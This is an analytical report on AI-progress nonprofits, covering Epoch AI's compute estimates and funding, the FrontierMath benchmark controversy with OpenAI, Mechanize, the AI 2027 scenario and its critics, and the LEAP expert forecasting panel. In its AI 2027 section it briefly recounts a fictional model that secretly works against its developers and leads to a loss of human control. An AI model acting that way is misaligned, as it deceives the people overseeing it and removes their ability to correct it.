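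Apollo itself describes company fees as a temporary arrangement until better mechanisms exist. One possibility is for all the companies to pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluators. That would pay for larger teams without letting a company pick its own evaluator, but the companies would have to give up a choice the White House Accord leaves them.

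## Epoch AI: measuring AI progress and disclosing who pays

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI and studies where the technology is heading. Jaime Sevilla, its director, started it with several colleagues in 2022. It charges AI companies for some of its work, which METR refuses to do, and publishes a list of its donors and clients.

Epoch AI's central product is a database of more than 3,200 machine learning systems, going back to 1950, with figures on their size, cost and hardware. It also publishes data on chips, data centres and test results, which anyone can reuse for free. The UK government and Stanford's AI Index cite its research, and Our World in Data, a popular statistics site, republishes some of its data. Epoch AI also publishes short analyses of single trends. According to its *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged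 using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

Epoch also designs benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and runs publicly available models on them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from different benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September 2026 without leading in software engineering, so the top-scoring model isn't necessarily best at everything.

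In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla says he thinks the data are needed because the few people who work closely with the technology know most about it, while everyone else, including policymakers and journalists, gets a limited and delayed view.

### What a compute estimate measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It matters in law as well as research, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies often keep the number to themselves. If Epoch knows enough about the hardware, it can estimate it:

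training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a fraction of their peak speed. They run below their peak partly because they have to wait for data from memory or from other chips.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a good example because Epoch AI published ranges for the first two inputs when it estimated the cost of the training run. The range for utilisation is what Epoch AI considers typical of large runs.

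| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate |
| Running time | 90 days | 165 days | Training probably began in May and ended in September |
| Peak speed per chip | 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | Nvidia's specifications, rounded, for 16-bit numbers |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | Other large training runs |

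Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the low inputs give 40,000 × 7.8 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.3, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The high inputs give about 7 × 10²⁶. At Epoch's range of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. These are extremes, because the inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high at once.

Only the peak speed is a published specification, and it depends on an assumption about number format, because the chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Satellite images of a data centre don't show how many of its chips OpenAI used for this model. The utilisation figure comes from other models.

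This uncertainty doesn't affect how the EU rule applies, because even the low estimate is nine times the EU threshold. It could matter in California, because the low estimate falls just short of SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator there might want to see OpenAI's own records.

For some models, Epoch AI doesn't have even a rough idea of the hardware. It estimated the compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. This is a sensible way to fill a gap, but the estimates can't show how much ability a given amount of compute produces, because Epoch had to assume that relationship to make them. In an earlier count, Epoch found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Video generators had no standard benchmarks, so it judged them by users' preferences and their developers' computing resources. The count therefore mixes fairly direct estimates with educated guesses.

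### Can the people who choose the numbers be neutral?

Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies. It takes no position on whether AI progress is good for the world, and says its staff disagree about that. It will do work that speeds AI up or slows it down, as long as the main purpose is to improve public understanding.

Sevilla gives an example of what Epoch might do instead of making recommendations. If a law regulated models above a compute threshold, Epoch could estimate how many developers it would affect, and point out that keeping the number small would require raising the threshold. Supporters and opponents of the law could both use this analysis. But a legislator who sees how many companies the law would affect, and not how many accidents it might prevent, knows more about its costs than its benefits. Epoch's choice of what to count could therefore influence the vote even without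 a recommendation.

National statistics offices have the same problem. Governments pay close attention to economic growth partly because statisticians measure it so regularly, yet few people would call a growth figure lobbying. Statisticians earn trust by publishing their methods and reporting their results regardless of which side they help. Epoch does much of this, releasing its data and documentation so critics can redo its estimates with different assumptions.

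Sevilla has said that the forecast *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* both draw heavily on Epoch's work, though he doesn't share their outlook. Their reliance on it is good evidence that Epoch isn't tailoring its data to its director's opinions. Its choice of topics may not be neutral, however, as Epoch acknowledges having "an opinionated view on what questions are most important to work on". Laws may refer to chips and computing power partly because these are much easier to measure than most of the harms people worry about.

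Paid work could influence that choice of topics. Epoch AI's *Funders*, in a copy from 1 November 2026, names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI among its clients and partners, along with the EU AI Office, a UK government department and the investment firm Bridgewater. Before accepting a project, Epoch says it considers whether the results will be public and whether it will have full editorial independence over "publishable outputs". It makes exceptions, for example when it advises a government on a sensitive topic. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidise its clients.

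Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the shares will gain most if AI advances quickly, which is when its work would matter most. That makes sense as a hedge, but investors are among Epoch's clients, and evidence that AI progress was stalling could reduce the value of its savings. Epoch doesn't state how much it holds or in which companies. Publishing those details would let readers judge whether the conflict is trivial.

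### What the funding list shows

The same list gives dates and amounts for most large donations since June 2022. Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million, or about 96%, of the $50.1 million in donations with a stated amount. Jaan Tallinn and his Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another $1.2 million. Donations from everyone else on the list, including $200,000 from Aschenbrenner for a benchmark pilot, total less than $1 million.

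Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch, in October 2026, was $22.7 million. Its staff had recommended $68 million over three years, almost exactly three times as much, so this is probably the first of three instalments. If so, Epoch will depend on one funder for several more years.

The 96% is a share of listed donations, which isn't the same as a share of income. The list leaves out:

- what companies and governments pay Epoch, since it names them without amounts
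- donations below $70,000, and some paid projects below $30,000
- the size of a Schmidt Sciences gift for a mathematics benchmark
- any gains from Epoch's investments

The missing fees matter most. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known benchmark, and neither organization has published the price. A forum commenter used Epoch's job adverts to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. His figures may be too high, because he assumed about 1,000 problems and OpenAI had commissioned 300. But if the benchmark cost $2 million, OpenAI would have contributed more than any donor on the list except Coefficient.

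The list is still unusually informative. Readers can see the size and date of almost every large grant, and the threshold for listing a donation is now below the $100,000 used in an older version, Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. Epoch AI would fill the biggest gap by publishing the total of its company fees each year, which would not reveal the price of any one contract.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The problems had to stay secret because a model trained on the answers could repeat them without doing any mathematics.

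The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and received the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share them with other companies or reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission to disclose that involvement before announcing the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI agreed only shortly before it presented its o3 model on 20 December.

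OpenAI said that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The new sentence didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had the answers.

In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, revealed that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems in case they leaked. Most had apparently assumed that only Epoch would have the full set. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" and advised readers to scrutinise OpenAI's claims very closely.

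Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum that Epoch had made a mistake and should have insisted on being open with contributors. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying. This only partly excuses Epoch, because by its later account the contract let it tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it didn't name the company. Sevilla has since written that Epoch told only those who asked.

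Some of the mathematicians might have refused to help OpenAI, or asked it for more money than they would ask of a nonprofit. Others may have thought they were building a warning system for dangerous capabilities. Instead, they had given OpenAI, but not its competitors, a test it could run repeatedly to see which changes made its models better at mathematics.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Several readers told him to get that in writing, but one of the mathematicians doubted it would help much, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI complied. An OpenAI researcher said the company hadn't used the problems to guide o3's development. That may well be true, because OpenAI had received the data only a few months earlier, but the statement doesn't cover later models.

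Epoch's main safeguard was a holdout set, problems it kept back for independent testing. Besiroglu's first reply implied that this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch then clarified that it was finalising 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that this made the holdout an illusion, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems in advance. He also rejected Glazer's view that OpenAI had no incentive to lie, because a company racing to dominate a market can gain from a lie even if the truth comes out later. He's right that the holdout gives little protection against deliberate fraud, but it does protect against carelessness, such as engineers accidentally including a file of solutions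 in the training data. Carelessness is probably the more common cause of benchmark contamination.

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. On 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model, Epoch published a score of around 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* treated the gap as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. But BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, or tested on a different set of problems.

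Epoch deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering score for the company that had paid for the test. The score is also weak evidence that OpenAI didn't train o3 on the answers, because a model that had memorised them would probably have done better than 10%. The evidence would be stronger if Epoch had given a separate score for the holdout problems, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems in this test.

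Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about company funding and access before they start, and to disclose both when it releases a benchmark. It also plans to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give every company access on equal terms. FrontierMath's page now has a notice about OpenAI's funding, which Our World in Data reproduces alongside the scores. The notice accurately refers to OpenAI's exclusive access to "a subset" of the problems, but a reader could easily take that to mean a small part.

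### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The proportion rose after people checked them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The hardest group, Tier 4, had errors in 19 of its 50 problems.

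If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, so older scores may understate what models could do. Small differences between those scores mean little. Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, because few mathematicians outside the project could see the problems. Epoch published the error rate and kept the old version available, so others can see how much difference the corrections made.

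Epoch's funding page lists OpenAI as a partner in a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" but doesn't show what OpenAI did, what it paid, or whether the audit led to the June corrections. Epoch had a practical reason to involve OpenAI, which already had most of the FrontierMath problems and solutions.

But OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. A company checking a test will naturally look hardest at the questions its own model got "wrong". It will find cases where the model was right and the official answer was wrong, but miss cases where both made the same mistake. Even if every correction were justified, the company's score would rise more than it should. A human review of every problem, regardless of how models had answered, would avoid this. Epoch had promised a thorough human review, and it could remove most of the doubt by publishing how many of the corrections came from OpenAI.

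A newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses questions that mathematicians haven't solved, so there are no answers for a sponsor to see in advance. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced an expanded version in July. The benchmark still requires a reliable way to check proposed solutions, and Epoch lists OpenAI as a partner on the verifier for this.

### Mechanize

In April 2025, three months after apologising for FrontierMath, Besiroglu announced that he was leaving to start Mechanize with two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Sevilla later said four people had left. Mechanize set out to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would teach AI models to do people's jobs. Its stated goal was "the full automation of the economy", and it described its potential market as the roughly $60 trillion that workers around the world earn each year.

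The announcement drew fierce criticism. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the announcement as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into the development of more capable AI.

Many people in effective altruism were angry because donors worried about AI risk had funded Epoch for three years, and some of its staff were now using what they had learned there to speed up AI. Some people asked whether Mechanize had paid for any of Epoch's benchmark work. In his June 2025 statement, Sevilla answered in general terms that Epoch might negotiate a fair price when staff want to make money from work they did there. He didn't say whether it had done so with Mechanize.

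Defenders replied that Epoch had never been a safety organisation, and that its founders had long argued in public against the usual case for AI risk. Donors had paid for data and reports, and received them. But Epoch had also raised money and recruited on the movement's main forum, so some supporters had reason to think it shared their concerns. One person suggested that an organisation whose outlook changes should perhaps offer to return unspent grants. That would make more sense for a campaign group, whose donors pay for a point of view, than for Epoch, whose database is still as useful to donors worried about AI, whatever its staff think about the future.

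Sevilla joined the argument, writing that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. On balance, he wanted faster progress so that people alive today could benefit. He stressed that these were his own views and that his colleagues held a range of others.

Coefficient continued to fund Epoch, making an $8.5 million grant in the month Mechanize launched, which it may have decided on earlier, and a much larger one in October 2026. A funder that wanted Epoch to promote the funder's own fears about AI would probably not have done that. Coefficient's continued support suggests that Epoch's leaders can publicly disagree with their main donor without losing its funding, which might reassure many of Coefficient's other grantees.

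Safety funding helped AI development in one limited sense, because it paid for experience that Mechanize's founders brought to the company. It is hard to know how much difference this made, since other companies were also trying to automate work and Mechanize might have failed. The same grants also helped train Marius Hobbhahn, an Epoch co-founder who left to start Apollo Research. FrontierMath is a clearer case of Epoch helping a developer, because Epoch itself gave the problems to OpenAI at a time when grants and donations provided most of Epoch's funding.

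## AI 2027 and the LEAP panel: two ways to forecast for the public

Epoch AI mostly records what has already happened in AI. Two other nonprofits forecast AI's future for the public, in nearly opposite ways. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people at every task before the end of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks several hundred people for probabilities and reports the median.

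### From a trend to a story

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, previously wrote internal reports at OpenAI on how a race to build human-level AI might unfold. He left in 2024 over concerns that the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In a shorter scenario from 2021, he foresaw chip export controls and $100 million training runs. His co-authors on *AI 2027* included Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it engaging.

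Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists Jonas Vollmer as a team member. His investment firm, Macroscopic Ventures, was an early investor in Anthropic. A story about very powerful AI could conceivably help that investment, though in *AI 2027* a leading AI company loses control of its AI.

The forecast starts from METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* admits a fondness for straight trend lines. The forecasters wanted to predict when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a technical supplement, uses two methods. The simpler one extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough. The other starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work.

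Nobody knows how long the horizon needs to be. Lifland chose ten years and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The two figures differ by a factor of 80, or more than six doublings.

The scenario then adds a feedback loop, in which a company uses superhuman coders to build better AI. It measures the resulting speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because coding isn't the only thing that slows research down.

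The team relied on judgement for most other questions. It took comments from more than 100 readers and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people acted out the decisions of companies and governments. In the story, China steals one of OpenBrain's models, a later model secretly works against its developers, and an employee leaks the evidence to the New York Times. The plot splits into a "race" ending, in which humanity loses control and dies, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people stay in charge.

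All this detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts this tradeoff and says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail.

### Who read it

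The AI 2027 team says almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and a video about the scenario later drew millions of views. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended the scenario as a way to notice important questions, but added that nobody has a crystal ball.

AI 2027 also reached the White House. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He was still unsure after reading the paper, and his reasoning was close to the reasoning that leads to disaster in its race ending.

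### A curve that reaches infinity

The most thorough technical criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) concentrates on the timelines supplement and its code. The forecasters had given about a 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for *n* doublings is then a geometric series:

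months elapsed = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However large *n* becomes, the answer never exceeds 45. The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | about 130 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 40 | about 137 million working years | 180 | 44.3 |

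If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. When someone on Reddit changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. Changing the 10% to 20% would shorten the 45 months to 22.5, and changing it to 5% would lengthen them to 90. The original model included no uncertainty about the 10%, and there was little explanation of where the figure came from.

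A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, as titotal accepts, and the model stops using it once the horizon is long enough. The harder problem is that METR had only 11 data points, which aren't enough to show whether it is the right curve. Two curves that titotal fitted to them matched almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six such curves, each with a plausible-sounding story, predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive anywhere from within a year to never.

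titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was going 66% faster than in 2022, though Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI tools was 3–30%. And a graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the scenario's prediction hadn't come from the model at all.

### The authors' reply

Lifland, who had checked the critique for errors before it came out, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He apologised for the graph, dropped one of the arguments for the curve and paid titotal a $500 bounty. His revised model moved the median date for a superhuman coder to 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, but still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

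He defended the curve's general shape by arguing that later doublings should come more easily, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He also thought that forecasters have to estimate things they can't measure, and that his was the "least bad" model available. *The practical value of flawed models*, a friendly response to titotal, shows how much such estimates can depend on opinion. Its writer had tried the code and set the probability of the superexponential curve to about zero because the curve looked suspect.

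Lifland is right that no forecast of superhuman AI can avoid guesswork, so readers are trusting the forecasters' intuition, and the code mostly calculates what follows from it. The original presentation made this too easy to miss. Lifland wrote that he might add a prominent warning about the guessed inputs, but hesitated because people outside his circle might conclude that the forecast was useless. He wondered whether he was rationalising an earlier choice. He also pointed out that the supplement had displayed, at the top, a slower forecast from FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's median as 2032, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050.

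### Grading the story

Because the scenario names so many numbers, people can check it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the measurable parts of the world moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. Some of the results were:

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
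| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team graded its own predictions. Averaging all 15 would have given 75%, but seven concerned computing power, so the team, to its credit, averaged by category and reported the lower figure. Its verdict on time horizons is more awkward, because progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph the public had seen.

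In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall figure to 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from the update no longer counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the coding test on which the scenario had done badly. In the scenario, China merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026, but the update records this as a clear miss because the team saw no sign of it.

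### Moving dates

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its forecast date for the end of the world. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that several of them compared an old mode with a new median. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. If someone gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2029.

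The group concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. They did move, though. These are its leaders' median dates for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
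| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2018, Kokotajlo's median had been around 2070. He has at least kept revising his forecast in response to events, but an official who planned around any one of these dates would soon have needed a new plan.

By August 2026 the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again. The group now prefers to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift at full automation at 20. Full automation here means that the leading company would sooner fire its human engineers than give up AI for coding. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation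 around May 2028.

This method is less sensitive to its assumptions than the old one. Assuming a current uplift of 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in a trial, moves the date only to spring 2029. But Kokotajlo's doubling time is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and METR's first trial showed how badly programmers can misjudge their own speed. His colleague Brendan Halstead, who trusted the full model less, gave full automation a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

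The group also now bases its dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This makes the forecasts more useful to someone deciding whether to intervene, but harder to prove wrong. If a date passes after any serious slowdown, the forecasters can say that their assumption didn't hold.

### How LEAP works

FRI's chief scientist and co-founder is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring how well experts predict events. For LEAP, FRI recruited 339 experts, including computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. It also recruited about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that some of these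 superforecasters came from a tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded the panel. Its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years.

Panelists answer a new set of questions roughly every month for three years. Where possible, FRI asks about things outsiders can check, such as benchmark scores or company valuations. It repeats some questions, which shows whether panelists change their minds. It also collects written reasons for their answers, which totaled 1.7 million words in the early rounds.

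FRI usually reports the median forecast, which a few extreme answers can't move much. But a median doesn't show how much experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, if two experts expect AGI in 2040 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years, the variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. Their central dates are ten years either side of 2050, so the variance between them is also 100. The panel's median would be 2050, although neither expert's forecast is centered on that date.

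Some questions have no measurable answer, so FRI asks panelists to predict what the panel itself will say later. For example, LEAP's first report described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of panelists would eventually choose each as the best match. FRI then mistakenly announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%.

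titotal wrote a full explanation of this error as well, and FRI corrected both its report and the launch post, as the comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* record. LEAP is easier to defend than a story, but its numbers still need careful reading.

### What the panel expects

FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest median forecasts for AGI, which it defines as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

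The condition is easy to omit, but it changes the forecast. Half of 80% is 40%, so the medians together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the unconditional median must be later than 2050.

These dates are roughly 15 to 20 years later than the ones Lifland and Kokotajlo gave in January 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo's definition requires AI to match top experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so the definitions don't explain the gap and the two groups really do disagree. Murphy and colleagues likewise found that most LEAP forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

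Recent evidence suggests that the panel's forecasts of AI progress are too slow, at least on benchmarks. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters in an earlier FRI tournament also underestimated it. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

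Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. In a separate survey about AI in 2025, respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it scored 81%. However, they underestimated AI companies' revenue by half.

### What a track record can prove

The Brier score is a standard way to grade probabilities. For each question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts scored 0.84, both far worse than if they had answered 50%.

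One bad score proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Comparing two forecasters takes many questions. Suppose Ada says 70% every time, Bo says 50% every time, and the events happen 70% of the time. Bo scores 0.25 on every question, while Ada scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't. Ada's average is better by only 0.04, and the difference varies so much between questions that it takes about 84 independent questions before her lead is twice its standard error.

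AI questions are rarely independent. If a new training method works, models improve on a dozen benchmarks at once, and forecasters who expected fast progress get a dozen questions right for the same reason. Questions also vary in difficulty, and anyone can get a good Brier score on easy ones. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) adjusts for difficulty when it tests AI models as forecasters. On its adjusted scale, GPT-4 scored 0.131 and GPT-4.5, which is nearly two years newer, scored 0.101 (FRI, 2025).

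Forecasts about the 2030s can't be scored yet, and the years before then provide only weak evidence about them. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 3%. If it doesn't arrive, their scores are 0.04 and 0.0009, and the second forecaster's is better. But the second gave that outcome only about 1.2 times the probability the first did (97% against 80%), so the first would have little reason to abandon their view. If AGI did arrive, the first would have given that outcome nearly seven times the probability the second did. The date in *AI 2027*'s title could therefore pass without AGI, and people could still learn little about whether 2030 or 2050 is the better guess.

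Skill on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI, as Lifland and Mechanize do, because they disagree about what benchmarks measure. So when LEAP's experts underestimate benchmark scores, that is a reason to move their AGI dates earlier, but it can't show by how much.

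### Is a scenario research or advocacy?

A median of 2050 doesn't give an official much to act on. *AI 2027* raises questions that a survey can easily miss, such as who would know about a company's best model if the company kept it internal, or what a president would do if China stole it. An official can find those questions useful without believing the dates. But a vivid story also makes one path feel more likely than it is, and the title ties this story to a particular year. The website now has notes about the authors' later medians and the corrected model, but few of the original million visitors have probably seen them.

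LEAP's caution can also mislead. A reader who sees "2050" may conclude that the problem can wait, even though some of the panel expects AGI much sooner. Officials should care at least as much about the chance of AGI by 2030 or 2035 as about the median, because preparing too late could do far more harm than preparing too early.

*AI 2027* says that it aims for predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation. There is good evidence for this, since the team published its code, paid a critic for finding mistakes and reported that progress had been slower than it predicted. The team also says it wouldn't endorse many of the choices made even in the happier ending. In the comments on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, someone who had helped shape the project argued that few works so accessible try as hard to persuade readers only if their claims are true.

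But Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also wanted to change minds. In the foreword to the PDF edition, they write that dismissing talk of superintelligence as hype would be "a grave mistake", and on the website they say they hope to start a conversation about how to "steer toward positive futures". In the story, racing leads to catastrophe and slowing down avoids it, so most readers will take it as a policy recommendation, whether or not it was meant as one. Since then the group has published *AI 2040: Plan A* and a post on domestic regulation, and has adapted its forecasting model to predict the effects of policies that restrict computing power.

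The timelines supplement is speculative research, and the story is an argument for taking it seriously. The story isn't advocacy in the strict sense because it doesn't propose a particular law. Combining the two is legitimate, but it gives the group a stake in having been roughly right, since a badly wrong forecast would also weaken its policy advice. Having an outsider grade the forecast, with the list of predictions and the averaging method settled in advance, would remove the most obvious doubt about the group's scores.

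## Fellows, RAND and Senate witnesses: how nonprofits advise government

Vice President Vance read *AI 2027* himself, but few officials have time to compare forecasts or check a benchmark. They rely on their staff, outside experts who help draft policy, and witnesses. The AI safety field has contributed to all three. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technologists in government offices, RAND helped the Biden White House write its main executive order on AI, and evaluators such as METR give evidence to Congress and advise regulators.

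### How a fellowship works

The Horizon Fellowship is for people who know a technology and want to work on policy. Applicants need an interest in AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology, but they don't need policy experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) encouraged current students and recent graduates to apply for the 2027 cohort. Successful applicants get ten weeks of part-time training, and Horizon helps them find a position at a federal agency, a congressional office or committee, or a think tank.

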